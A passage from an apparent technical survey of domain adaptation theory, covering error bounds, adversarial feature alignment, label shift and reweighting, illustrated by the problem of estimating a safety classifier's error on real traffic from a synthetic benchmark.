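Other ways of using unlabelled data have gained ground. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) groups the main methods for adapting image-text models with plentiful unlabelled data under self-training, entropy optimisation and external resources, with no main heading for feature alignment. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) train candidate models on one part of the source data and a separate model on the rest. They then choose among the candidates using the separate model's predictions on the target data as stand-in labels. Their guarantees hold only under covariate shift.

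### Testing invariance with a fresh discriminator

If the discriminator does no better than chance during training, the features may be invariant, or the discriminator may just be poor. The encoder changes at every step, so the discriminator is always working on features slightly different from those it has learned to separate. The encoder's updates also only have to raise the loss of that discriminator with its current parameters, so information it isn't using at the time can stay in the features.

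Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an encoder can retain information that its adversary fails to detect. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets, using a reversed gradient to remove information about the author's race, which had been inferred largely from dialect. The method is the same as in domain adaptation, with race in place of domain. By the end of training, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

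Without adversarial training the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information. Five adversaries at once reduced the figure to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train. Instability is a common complaint about adversarial training. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias from text classifiers, reports abandoning it as "highly unstable and impractical".

Elazar and Goldberg advise checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data. For a safety classifier, a developer would freeze the encoder, set aside equal numbers of benchmark and traffic messages that it never trained on, and compute their features. A new discriminator would train on half of these messages and take its test on the other half. It is worth trying several kinds, since a deeper network may find a difference that a linear one misses. Ganin and colleagues turn the test error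 ε of the best discriminator into a distance, the proxy A-distance:

distance = 2 × (1 − 2ε)

The distance is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the adversary's own accuracy would imply a distance of about zero, but the fresh classifier gives 0.24 on the original tweets and 0.39 on the unseen ones.

The test can prove that features differ, but an accuracy near chance doesn't prove that they match. With 2,000 test messages, an accuracy between about 48% and 52% is consistent with chance. Suppose the encoder has matched 99% of the traffic perfectly to the benchmark, and the remaining 1% is a new kind of jailbreak with features unlike any in the benchmark. Even the best possible discriminator would be right only 50.5% of the time. A developer would need about 40,000 test messages to distinguish that from chance,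 even though the 1% could contain every unsafe message in the traffic.

Good performance doesn't always come with a small distance between domains either. Ganin and colleagues examined an earlier method that learns features by reconstructing product reviews from corrupted copies. Its features improved sentiment classification on new kinds of product, but made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw text did. The researchers acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory. When they added adversarial training, the distance fell, and accuracy rose in nine of twelve transfers between product types.

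## What error bound does domain adaptation theory give?

Much of the work on invariant features rests on a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier in a chosen class:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The divergence is the largest difference between benchmark and traffic in how often a pair of classifiers from the class disagrees. The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class can reach. A developer can measure source error and approximate the divergence without labelled traffic, but λ depends on the traffic's true labels.

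### Deriving the bound

The class might be all the linear probes that someone could train on a language model's activations. Let h be the safety classifier, which has to belong to the class, and let h* be the member with the lowest joint error. Nobody needs to know which classifier h* is for the argument to work. Write dis_S(h, h′) for the share of benchmark messages on which two classifiers give different labels, and dis_T(h, h′) for the same share in the traffic. The divergence is then

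d = largest value of |dis_S(h, h′) − dis_T(h, h′)| over all pairs in the class

Suppose two probes give opposite labels to every role-play prompt and agree on everything else. If role-play makes up 1% of the benchmark and 12% of the traffic, their disagreement rate is 11 percentage points higher on the traffic, so d is at least 0.11.

The proof has three steps:

1. If h mislabels a traffic message, then either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree. So the target error of h ≤ the target error of h* + dis_T(h, h*).
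2. By the definition of d, dis_T(h, h*) ≤ dis_S(h, h*) + d.
3. There are only two labels, so when h and h* disagree on a benchmark message, one of them is wrong. So dis_S(h, h*) ≤ the source error of h + the source error of h*.

Combining these leaves the source error of h, the divergence, and λ, which is the sum of the two errors of h*. Steps 1 and 3 use the triangle inequality, with the true labels as a third classifier. No step assumes that a message has the same label in both domains. If a different policy governs the traffic, λ includes the effect.

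Papers differ by a factor of two in how they define the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues double the quantity above in their definition and halve it in the bound. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) does neither, and the calculations below follow it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) drops the doubling but keeps the halving when it restates the older bound, so anyone who used its definition and bound as written would count only half the divergence.

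### Which terms a developer can measure

Source error is the easiest term in the bound to estimate. In the running example, 10,000 labelled prompts give an estimate of 3.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, as long as the classifier was not trained on those prompts.

The divergence needs only unlabelled messages, because every pair of classifiers doubles as a domain discriminator. Take the set of messages on which the two disagree, and guess "traffic" inside the set and "benchmark" outside it. If the set holds 97% of the traffic and 1% of the benchmark, the guesses are right 98% of the time on equal numbers of each, and the disagreement differs by 0.96 between the domains. In general,

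d ≥ 2 × discriminator accuracy − 1

This is half the proxy A-distance that Ganin and colleagues use. It equals d only for the best discriminator in the class, and finding that discriminator is computationally intractable in general, even for linear classifiers. A trained discriminator therefore gives a lower estimate of d, but an upper bound on error requires an upper bound on d. If a developer puts the lower estimate into the formula, the true error can exceed the result even when λ is zero.

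The discriminator also has to suit the type of classifier. For linear probes, it should be a pair of linear probes that flags inputs on which they disagree. A deep network discriminator's accuracy could overstate the divergence for linear probes.

Finite samples add a further term. For v, the VC dimension of the class (a measure of its flexibility), m unlabelled messages from each domain and a failure probability δ, Ben-David and colleagues add

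4 × √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

A linear probe on 4,096 features has a VC dimension of 4,097. With 10,000 messages from each domain, the bound's sample-size term is about 11, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 260 million messages from each domain. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so they would need even more.

λ is out of reach altogether without labelled traffic. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. The same labels would also give the target error directly. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, describe a consistent way to estimate λ, but it too requires some target labels.

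In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible, reasoning that one good sentiment classifier probably exists for all products because positive words are positive whatever the product. A developer could argue similarly that one classifier could apply a content policy correctly to both synthetic and real prompts. This is plausible if the same policy governs both and the hypothesis class is rich enough, but it is an assumption about the labels of real prompts, which nobody has seen.

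λ can include the target error that the bound is meant to estimate. For example, if the class contains only the deployed classifier, no pair can disagree, so the divergence is zero and λ is the classifier's own source error plus its own target error. The theorem then says only that the target error is at most itself plus twice the source error, which is always true and gives no information about the target error. Enlarging the class can lower λ, because there are more candidates for h*, but it can also raise the divergence, because there are more pairs that might disagree.

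### The bound for the running example

Suppose a discriminator in the relevant class distinguishes the synthetic benchmark from the real traffic with 98% accuracy. The divergence is then at least 0.96, and the bound is at least 0.035 + 0.96 = 0.995 before adding λ, so the classifier could be wrong on almost every message without exceeding the bound.

The change in prevalence alone would make the bound loose. If both error rates carry over, the classifier flags 48.5% of the benchmark and 2.9% of the traffic. Most hypothesis classes also include a classifier that never flags anything. The two classifiers disagree on exactly the messages that the first one flags, so d is at least 0.485 − 0.029 = 0.456. The bound is then at least 0.49, while the true error is 2.03%.

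Suppose the developer aligns the features until the best possible discriminator is right only 55% of the time, and the adapted classifier still has a source error of 3.5%.

| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy of the best discriminator | at least 98% | 55% |
| Divergence | at least 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Bound without λ | at least 0.995 | 0.135 |
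| λ | unknown | unknown, for new features |

The bound has fallen to 0.135 plus λ, but λ is now the lowest joint error that any label head can reach using the new encoder's features, without the information the encoder has discarded. In this example λ must be large, because features that match so closely cannot reflect a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1%. The bound also applies to the adapted classifier, not the model the developer wanted to evaluate. Even if λ were zero, a classifier could miss every unsafe message and still have an error below 13.5%.

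Experiments with labelled target data suggest that alignment often raises λ. In *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made image features more transferable but worse at separating the classes. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) estimated λ by training a small network on the adapted features with labels from both domains, and found that domain-adversarial training had increased it. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier measurement in which the best joint error was much higher on adversarially aligned features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network. A likely reason is that matching the overall distributions can mix examples from different classes, as *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised* (2019) describes. For a safety classifier, this would place the features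 of real attacks among those of harmless benchmark prompts.

### What happens when researchers compute such bounds

Few researchers have tried to compute domain adaptation error bounds in practice. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 published bounds. By their account, 22 contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels, and none of the original papers had computed its full bound. Researchers had mostly used the bounds to guide algorithm design.

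Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds on two image tasks, digits and chest X-rays. They built the tasks so that covariate shift held and every kind of target image also occurred in the source, which are close to the most favourable conditions for the problem. All four bounds exceeded 1, so they were uninformative. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to set up the analysis. Of these, the tightest bound that needed no target labels weighted each source image by how much more common it was in the target. The researchers assumed that these weights were known exactly, and the bound applies to the average error of a random family of networks rather than the error of a single network.

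Chuang and colleagues approximated the Ben-David bound for image classifiers, leaving out λ. Averaged over pairs of domains, the result differed from the true target error by 45 percentage points on digits and 28 on everyday objects. It tended to be too high, even though omitting λ and searching incompletely for the worst pair of classifiers can only lower it. The divergence is based on the two classifiers whose disagreement changes most between domains, and the real classifier and h* may be very different from that pair.

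The divergence works better as a relative measure. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell types of Amazon review apart, and found that target error was higher for more distant types. They warned that their curves could not be read as values of the true error, since the distance alone was well above one half for two of the source types. A developer might use such distances to find which of several benchmarks is closest to the traffic, but not to state an error rate.

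### Measuring the change in labels directly

Zhao and colleagues proposed a bound without λ. Write f_S(x) for the probability that message x counts as unsafe on the benchmark, and f_T(x) for the same probability in the traffic. These are the two labelling functions. The bound is

target error ≤ source error + d′ + the smaller of two averages of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, one over the benchmark and one over the traffic

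where d′ is a divergence of the same kind as before, extended to classifiers that give scores. The derivation uses f_S in place of h*. On the traffic, the classifier's disagreement with f_T is at most its disagreement with f_S plus the average gap between the two functions. Its disagreement with f_S changes by at most d′ between the domains, and on the benchmark that disagreement is simply the source error. Using f_T first gives the other average.

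Zhao and colleagues state this bound for any class of classifiers, but the middle step works only if the class is rich enough to include the labelling functions. Without that condition the bound can fail, as it does for a class with two members, "always safe" and "always unsafe". The divergence for this class is zero, and if every text keeps its label, the last term is zero as well. The bound would then require the error on the traffic to be no higher than the error on the benchmark, but in the running example "always unsafe" has an error of 50% on the benchmark and 99% on the traffic. Ben-David and colleagues had earlier proved a version that avoids the condition by comparing the domains on every possible set of messages, but that divergence can't be estimated accurately from a finite sample for arbitrary distributions.

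This version has a separate term for conditional shift. Suppose that threats in dialogue make up 2% of the traffic in the novelists' application and 0.5% of the benchmark, and that only the benchmark counts them as unsafe. If the two policies agree on everything else, the last term is 0.005. A developer might be able to estimate this term without using customer data, by having annotators relabel a sample of the benchmark under the application's policy. That would work for differences in the written rules, but not where the right label depends on who is asking or what came earlier in the conversation.

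If the covariate shift assumption holds and the class contains a function that applies the content policy perfectly, the last term is zero and everything left in the bound can in principle be measured. But a class that rich probably also contains a function that separates synthetic prompts from real ones, which would push d′ back towards 1.

Aligning the features of the two domains does not solve this problem either. Breitholtz and Johansson note that covariate shift in the inputs does not guarantee covariate shift in the learned features. An encoder may map a harmless benchmark prompt and a new jailbreak to the same features, which then need different labels in the two domains even though the correct label for each text is unchanged. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, perfect alignment raises λ from 0 to 1 and makes the two labelling functions disagree as much as possible.

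### A penalty for flexible encoders

Chuang and colleagues kept a form of λ but moved some of what it hides into a term that involves no labels. Their bound covers a label head f on top of an encoder g:

target error ≤ source error + feature divergence + encoder penalty + λ′

The feature divergence is d for label heads on the aligned features. The encoder penalty is also the largest change in disagreement between two classifiers, but these classifiers share a label head and have different encoders. It is large if swapping one encoder for another could change few labels on the benchmark but many on the traffic.

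The proof applies the triangle inequality twice, first changing the label head and then the encoder. The remaining term is

λ′ = lowest value, over label heads f′ and encoders g′, of 2 × source error(f′, g) + source error(f′, g′) + target error(f′, g′)

In the older bound, λ for aligned features includes the target error of the best label head on the current encoder, so a bad alignment can raise λ without the developer being able to detect it. In this bound, the only target error in λ′ is that of f′ with g′, where g′ can be any encoder in the class. The current encoder g affects λ′ only through source error, which a developer can measure. A bad alignment now affects the bound mainly through the encoder penalty.

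A two-dimensional example in the paper illustrates the risk. A linear encoder cannot align the domains perfectly, because their prevalences differ slightly, but its best alignment gives the lowest possible target error. A flexible encoder can score better on the training objective, reaching zero, and still mislabel every target example.

The same trade-off appeared with real data. As Chuang and colleagues added layers to the encoder, target error first fell and then rose on product reviews, digits and objects. On one digit task, the error ended 19.8% above its lowest point. Adding seven layers to the label head instead changed target error by only 0.9%. For a safety classifier built on a large language model, this is a reason to freeze most of the model and align only a small adapter, because full fine-tuning could reach a very large class of encoders.

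But the penalty is also a maximum over pairs, so any search for it gives only a lower bound, and λ′ still depends on target labels. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this kind are hard to compute explicitly. They instead estimate error with check models, which are domain-adapted models whose predictions stand in for the missing labels.

### Shift multiaccuracy

In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026) proposed a tighter benchmark in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. It keeps λ and replaces the other two terms, source error and divergence, with a single quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

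SMAE = largest value, over all classifiers f in the class, of dis_T(h, f) − source error of f

Computing the SMAE takes benchmark labels and unlabelled traffic. Each f is an alternative to the deployed classifier h. An alternative matters if it does well on the benchmark but often disagrees with h on the traffic, because the benchmark then gives little reason to trust h over f. If some f is wrong on 4% of the benchmark and disagrees with h on 30% of the traffic, the SMAE is at least 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

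The target error of a classifier h is at most SMAE + λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*. The proof is shorter than that of the older bound. The target error of h is at most dis_T(h, h*) plus the target error of h*, and by definition dis_T(h, h*) is at most SMAE plus the source error of h*. The new bound is at least as tight as the older one because SMAE is never larger than source error plus divergence.

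Stavropoulos also shows that a suitable training method can make the SMAE at most the divergence plus a small tolerance, which removes source error from the bound. In the running example after alignment, this would lower the bound from 0.135 + λ to roughly 0.10 + λ. The lower bound does not automatically apply to a classifier that is already deployed, and a classifier trained to meet it may have to randomise some of its answers.

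The SMAE is exactly the largest amount by which target error could exceed λ, over every possible labelling of the same traffic, so this part of the bound cannot be improved without knowing something about the labels. It is not an estimate of the target error, because the bound also depends on λ. With an SMAE of 0.02, the target error is at most λ + 0.02, which could be 3% or 60%. Stavropoulos notes that λ is not observable, and that reweighting the benchmark to resemble the traffic can increase λ by an arbitrary amount.

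Finding the worst rival is also hard, and a search that misses it gives a figure that is too low. The paper's algorithms avoid this by either certifying that the SMAE is small or rejecting the data. For linear classifiers on normally distributed features, Stavropoulos proves that the running time of a broad family of such algorithms must grow at least as fast as the number of features raised to a power proportional to 1/tolerance. Halving the tolerance roughly squares that minimum. The algorithms are only required to accept the data when the benchmark and the traffic have the same distribution. When a discriminator can separate the two with 98% accuracy, the algorithms may reject the data and leave the developer without a certificate.

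## Why can well-aligned features hide a large error?

During alignment, the source error and the discriminator's accuracy can both look ideal while the classifier misclassifies every traffic message. Zhao and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional example of this.

### Perfect alignment with every label reversed

Suppose a single number x describes each message. Benchmark messages are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are unsafe. Traffic messages are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are unsafe. A classifier that flags everything between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0.

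Suppose the encoder adds 1 to each benchmark message and subtracts 1 from each traffic message. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart better than chance. But the unsafe messages are in the upper half of that range for the benchmark and in the lower half for traffic.

| Message | x | Feature | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | −0.25 | 0.75 | unsafe |
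| Traffic | 1.75 | 0.75 | safe |
| Benchmark | −0.75 | 0.25 | safe |
| Traffic | 1.25 | 0.25 | unsafe |

A label head receives only the feature, so its answer at 0.75, or at any other value, is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Source error and target error therefore sum to 1 for every label head, and λ has risen from 0 to 1. A label head with a source error of 3.5% has a target error of 96.5%, and any further improvement on the benchmark makes it worse on traffic.

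If the encoder instead mapped each traffic message to 2 − x, the domains would match just as exactly, and one label head could classify every message correctly. Both encoders get the same score on the training objective.

A safety classifier could have well-aligned features and a large error if the form of a message relates to harm differently in the two domains. Suppose the benchmark's generator wrote its harmful requests as long stories and its harmless ones as one-line questions. In the traffic, the long stories are harmless requests from novelists, and the harmful requests are blunt one-liners. Suppose also that half the messages are harmful in both domains, so prevalence doesn't differ. An encoder that keeps only the form of a message then produces matching features, because stories make up half of each dataset. A label head that flags stories makes no errors on the benchmark, but on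 the traffic it flags all the novelists and none of the harmful requests.

An encoder that kept the content of the request instead would do equally well on the benchmark and also classify real traffic correctly. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give an example with this structure in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Each input has two features, and either one separates the classes perfectly in the source and has the same distribution in both domains. Keeping one gives a target error of 0, while keeping the other gives an error of 1. The example satisfies covariate shift, and a perfect invariant representation exists, but the labelled source data and unlabelled target data are not enough to determine which feature to keep.

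Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature "label-flipping" if its correlation with the label has opposite signs in the two domains. They say there is currently no practical way to check whether alignment has found the true invariant features. A complete reversal would be unusual in real traffic, but a reversal in only one kind of content could produce the same clean training curves.

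### What a difference in prevalence forces

The reversal is only a possibility. When prevalence differs, exact alignment makes a large combined error certain.

A classifier's flag rate can differ from the prevalence only because of its mistakes. The difference equals the share of messages it wrongly flags minus the share it misses, so it cannot be larger than the error. If the features are exactly invariant, the label head must flag the same share q of messages in both domains. With π_S for the prevalence on the benchmark and π_T for the prevalence in traffic,

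source error ≥ |π_S − q| and target error ≥ |q − π_T|

Adding these gives

source error + target error ≥ |π_S − π_T|

In the running example, prevalence is 50% on the benchmark and 1% in the traffic, so the source and target errors sum to at least 0.49. If the aligned classifier keeps its source error of 3.5%, its target error is at least 45.5%. With the example's miss rate and false-positive rate, it flags 48.5% of benchmark messages and, because the features are aligned, 48.5% of the traffic. At most 1% of the traffic can be correctly flagged, so the target error is at least 47.5%, compared with 1% for a classifier that flags nothing.

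*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves that well-aligned features can hide a large target error even when the source error is zero. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, but three quarters of the target images are cats. If the features align exactly and the classifier is perfect on the source data, it will label half the target images as dogs, so its target accuracy can be at most 75%.

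The same inequality also gives a lower bound on λ. Since λ is the lowest possible sum of the two errors, exact alignment in the running example makes it at least 0.49, no matter how good the label head is.

The result still holds in a weaker form when alignment is only approximate. If the best discriminator is right 55% of the time, flag rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and the target error is still at least 35.5%. Conversely, a classifier whose rates carry over to traffic flags 48.5% of the benchmark and 2.9% of the traffic. Guessing "benchmark" for each flagged message and "traffic" for each unflagged one would then be right 73% of the time. A discriminator stuck at chance is therefore a sign of failure here, because features that support a good classifier must also reveal which domain a message came from.

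A developer would probably notice a classifier that flags half the traffic, but a smaller difference between the unsafe shares of the benchmark and the traffic is harder to spot. Suppose 3% of the benchmark and 1% of the traffic are unsafe, and the source error is 0.5%. Exact alignment then forces a target error of at least 1.5%, which is worse than the 1% error from flagging nothing, but a flag rate of around 3% would not look odd.

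### The published lower bound

Zhao and colleagues proved a different lower bound, which also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (√JS of the labels − √JS of the features)²

The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features do. Its proof treats the square root of the divergence as a distance and takes three steps, from the benchmark's true prevalence to its flag rate, then to the flag rate in traffic, then to the true prevalence in traffic. The first and last steps are each at most the square root of the error in that domain. The middle step is at most the distance between the features, because the flags are computed from them.

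For prevalences of 50% and 1%, the JS divergence between the label distributions is about 0.28. If the features are exactly invariant, the source and target errors must therefore sum to at least 0.14, which leaves at least about 10% for the target error. The direct argument from flag rates gives a lower bound of 0.49 on the same sum. When alignment is exact, this bound is always at least twice as large as the one from JS divergence, because for two classes the JS divergence cannot exceed the difference in prevalence.

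Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. In their one-dimensional example, the errors on the two domains sum to 1, but the bound is zero because half the messages are unsafe in both domains. The flag-rate argument also gives zero there. Matching the benchmark's prevalence to the traffic's would remove both lower bounds but leave the reversed labels undetected.

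Using separate encoders for the benchmark and the traffic does not help, because the same bound holds. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) extended this bound to any number of classes and to a popular variant in which the discriminator receives the classifier's predictions along with the features.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

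Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images with different proportions of each digit. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline was stronger when the researchers removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the source. A developer without target labels would see only the improving source accuracy.

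Wu, Kaushik and colleagues ran tests in which the class proportions differed between source and target by a known amount, so their results can be compared with the theoretical maximum. The last column gives this maximum, which is the highest target accuracy possible with exact alignment and no source errors.

| Task | Source training only | With adversarial alignment | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
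| Artificial data, one class rising from 50% to 90% | 89.4% | 59.1% | 60% |
| MNIST to USPS, target has only digits 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 50% |
| MNIST to USPS, target has only digits 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 50% |
| USPS to MNIST, target has only digits 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 50% |
| USPS to MNIST, target has only digits 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 50% |

Alignment lowered accuracy in four of the five tasks, and in two of them accuracy was almost exactly at the ceiling. The 57.6% result is possible because training does not align features exactly. When the class proportions matched, alignment helped in every case, raising accuracy from 66.7% to 78.5% on MNIST to USPS and from 49.4% to 81.9% in the other direction. These results come from small networks on simple images, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and would apply equally to a large language model.

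### Lost information and missing overlap

An encoder that makes the domains look alike usually does so by discarding information, so covariate shift can hold for the text but fail for the features. Johansson and colleagues show that if it holds for the text, it is generally guaranteed to hold for the features only when the encoder is invertible, meaning that the original message could be recovered from the features.

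They also prove that fixing an encoder can never lower λ or raise the divergence, because it leaves fewer classifiers to choose from.

Their alternative bound separates these effects:

target error ≤ reweighted source error + unsupported share + information loss

- **Reweighted source error** counts each benchmark mistake more heavily if its features are more common in traffic. The weights apply only where the benchmark has enough examples.
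- **Unsupported share** measures how much traffic has features that are rare or absent on the benchmark. The bound assumes the worst about these messages.
- **Information loss** is the extra error on traffic from what the encoder discarded, beyond what the benchmark would suggest.

A developer can estimate the first two terms. Johansson and colleagues call the third "unobservable" because it depends on the traffic's labels. It is zero for an invertible encoder, but such an encoder cannot increase the overlap between the domains, which is the purpose of aligning them. Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising encoders when the input is hard to reconstruct from their features. This might keep the third term small, but wouldn't measure that term.

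The unsupported share also shows why the distance between distributions is a poor guide. In the running example, the unsupported share could be zero even though the divergence is at least 0.456, if every kind of traffic message also appeared on the benchmark but in a different proportion. Johansson and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem, in which maximum mean discrepancy is smaller for two domains that only partly overlap than for two where the source covers the target completely.

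One experiment tested alignment under full overlap, using MNIST as the source and a copy with whole digits removed as the target. Training on the source alone should do well here, since the target contains nothing new. Adversarial training did steadily worse as more digits were removed. Retraining the final layers with target labels, while keeping the encoder frozen, restored almost all the accuracy. So in this experiment the features still contained the information needed to read the digits, and the error came from final layers that no longer fitted the target's features.

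### Reweighting the benchmark before aligning it

When prevalence differs, the most direct repair is to align the traffic's features with those of a reweighted benchmark instead of the original one. Tachet des Combes and colleagues weight each benchmark message by its class's share of traffic divided by that class's share of the benchmark. In the running example, an unsafe message gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a safe message gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

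The method assumes generalised label shift, which means that the features of unsafe messages have the same distribution in both domains, and so do the features of safe messages. Ordinary label shift requires the messages themselves to have the same distribution within each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues say that this clearly fails between synthetic and real images, which may not overlap at all, and it is just as doubtful for synthetic and real prompts. Generalised label shift requires only that there be an encoder whose features have the same distribution in both domains for each class.

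Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that the reweighted source error equals the target error if the assumption holds and the weights are right. In the running example, reweighting lowers the benchmark's missed share from 2.5% to 0.05% and raises its wrongly flagged share from 1% to 1.98%, giving the correct target error of 2.03%.

Unlabelled traffic can refute the assumption of generalised label shift but cannot confirm it. Under this assumption, the weighted benchmark and the traffic must have the same feature distribution, so if a discriminator can separate them, either the assumption or the weights are wrong. If it can't, the assumption may still be false, as in the one-dimensional example, where both weights are 1 and the features match exactly, but every label is reversed. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching features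 are enough for the assumption to hold if the feature space divides into regions that each contain a single class in both domains, but this condition also depends on the traffic's labels.

The test is also weakest for unsafe messages, which matter most. After reweighting, they carry only 1% of the benchmark's weight, so even if they didn't match the unsafe traffic at all, that mismatch would help a discriminator do barely better than chance.

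The method must also estimate the weights, which it does during training from the classifier's flag rate on traffic and its mistakes on the benchmark. This calculation itself assumes generalised label shift. All weights start at 1, which in the running example means that half the traffic is assumed to be unsafe. If the features aligned exactly at that stage with no source error, the classifier would flag half the traffic, and the estimated weights would stay at 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that any weights can persist in this way and say that convergence to the true ones is not guaranteed.

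In their experiments, the estimates were usually good enough to help. On digit tasks with 70% of the examples removed from half the source classes, plain adversarial training reached 83.2% accuracy, the reweighted version about 92.5%, and a version given the true weights 94.5%. These are the best accuracies at any point in training, and identifying that point requires target labels.

A larger comparison was less favourable. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target data, including a task of detecting toxic comments across demographic groups, without using target labels to choose settings or stopping points. When class proportions changed severely, most methods were less accurate than a model trained only on source data, and the reweighted adversarial methods often were too. Rebalancing the data during training and adjusting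 the final predictions to the estimated class proportions worked better, often adding 2 to 10 points of accuracy. On text, the best approach overall was to adjust the source-trained model's predictions without any alignment. This is a fairly strong reason for developers of text classifiers not to align by default.

### Aligning within each class

Another repair matches unsafe traffic with unsafe benchmark messages, and safe with safe, without trying to match the totals. In fact the totals can't match. If each class has the same features in both domains, then

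benchmark features − traffic features = (π_S − π_T) × (unsafe features − safe features)

where each term stands for a distribution. In the running example the factor is 0.49, so the difference is zero only if safe and unsafe messages have identical features, which would make them useless for classification. Luo and Ren prove the general version: when class proportions differ, overall alignment and alignment within classes exclude each other unless the features lose their ability to distinguish classes. They also prove that no encoder, by itself, can make features and labels jointly match. Some correction for prevalence is always necessary.

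Aligning features within each class requires knowing which traffic messages are unsafe. In practice, training has to use the model's own predictions in place of labels. If the model misclassifies novelists' stories as harmful requests, training will move the stories' features towards those of the harmful benchmark examples. The predictions will then agree with the features they helped to shape, and unlabelled traffic cannot reveal the mistake. Garg and colleagues note that even the milder assumption of small differences within each class is hard to verify from finite samples.

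Wu, Chen and colleagues avoid predicted labels by using several labelled sources. They look for features that have the same distribution within each class across all the sources, and assume that this pattern extends to the target. A developer with a dozen public safety datasets could use their labels to test whether the pattern holds across them, but would still have to assume that it extends to traffic. That assumption would be more plausible if the datasets differed from one another in the ways that traffic differs from all of them, but benchmarks that are all synthetic may share a style that no user writes in.

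If such features exist and the method identifies them correctly, they can also help detect failures in other adapted models. Wu, Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the target error of any such model, using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A developer could use this bound to detect that an alignment has gone wrong. However, the method loses some accuracy because requiring features to be stable across every source discards many that would have been useful on the target.

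### Relaxing the alignment

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues keep a single source but don't require equal distributions. They require only that no feature be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. Traffic may then concentrate in the safe region, as long as none of it falls where the benchmark has no examples. The running example needs 1 + β to be at least 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so β must be at least 0.98.

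On the artificial data, where β had to be at least 0.8, all five versions of the method exceeded 99% accuracy with β set to 4, and four of the five did with β set to 2. With β at 0.5, which is too small, accuracy ranged from 46% to 99.9%. Choosing β therefore requires some idea of the prevalence in traffic. A larger β is less likely to be too small, but it permits more wrong alignments and loosens the limit on target error. If the relaxed alignment is exact and the classes separate cleanly, the target error can be up to (1 + β) times the source error, or about 6.9% in the running example, before allowing for traffic whose labels the method cannot guarantee.

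That last allowance depends on the assumption that almost every traffic message is connected to a benchmark message by a chain of small changes, and that every message along the chain occurs in traffic and has the same correct label. A smooth encoder then can't send the two ends of the chain to opposite sides of the gap between safe and unsafe features. In the one-dimensional example, no such chain exists because the benchmark ends at 0 and the traffic starts at 1.

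Unlabelled traffic can show whether chains of similar messages exist, for a given measure of similarity, but not whether the label stays the same along them. A constant label is a demanding condition for a safety classifier, since changing a few words can turn a permitted chemistry question into a prohibited one. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that connectedness may not cover completely separate domains, and synthetic prompts and real traffic appear to be such domains when a discriminator can tell them apart 98% of the time. They also leave open how to guarantee that training finds the desired alignment.

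## Which assumptions about the shift make the error knowable?

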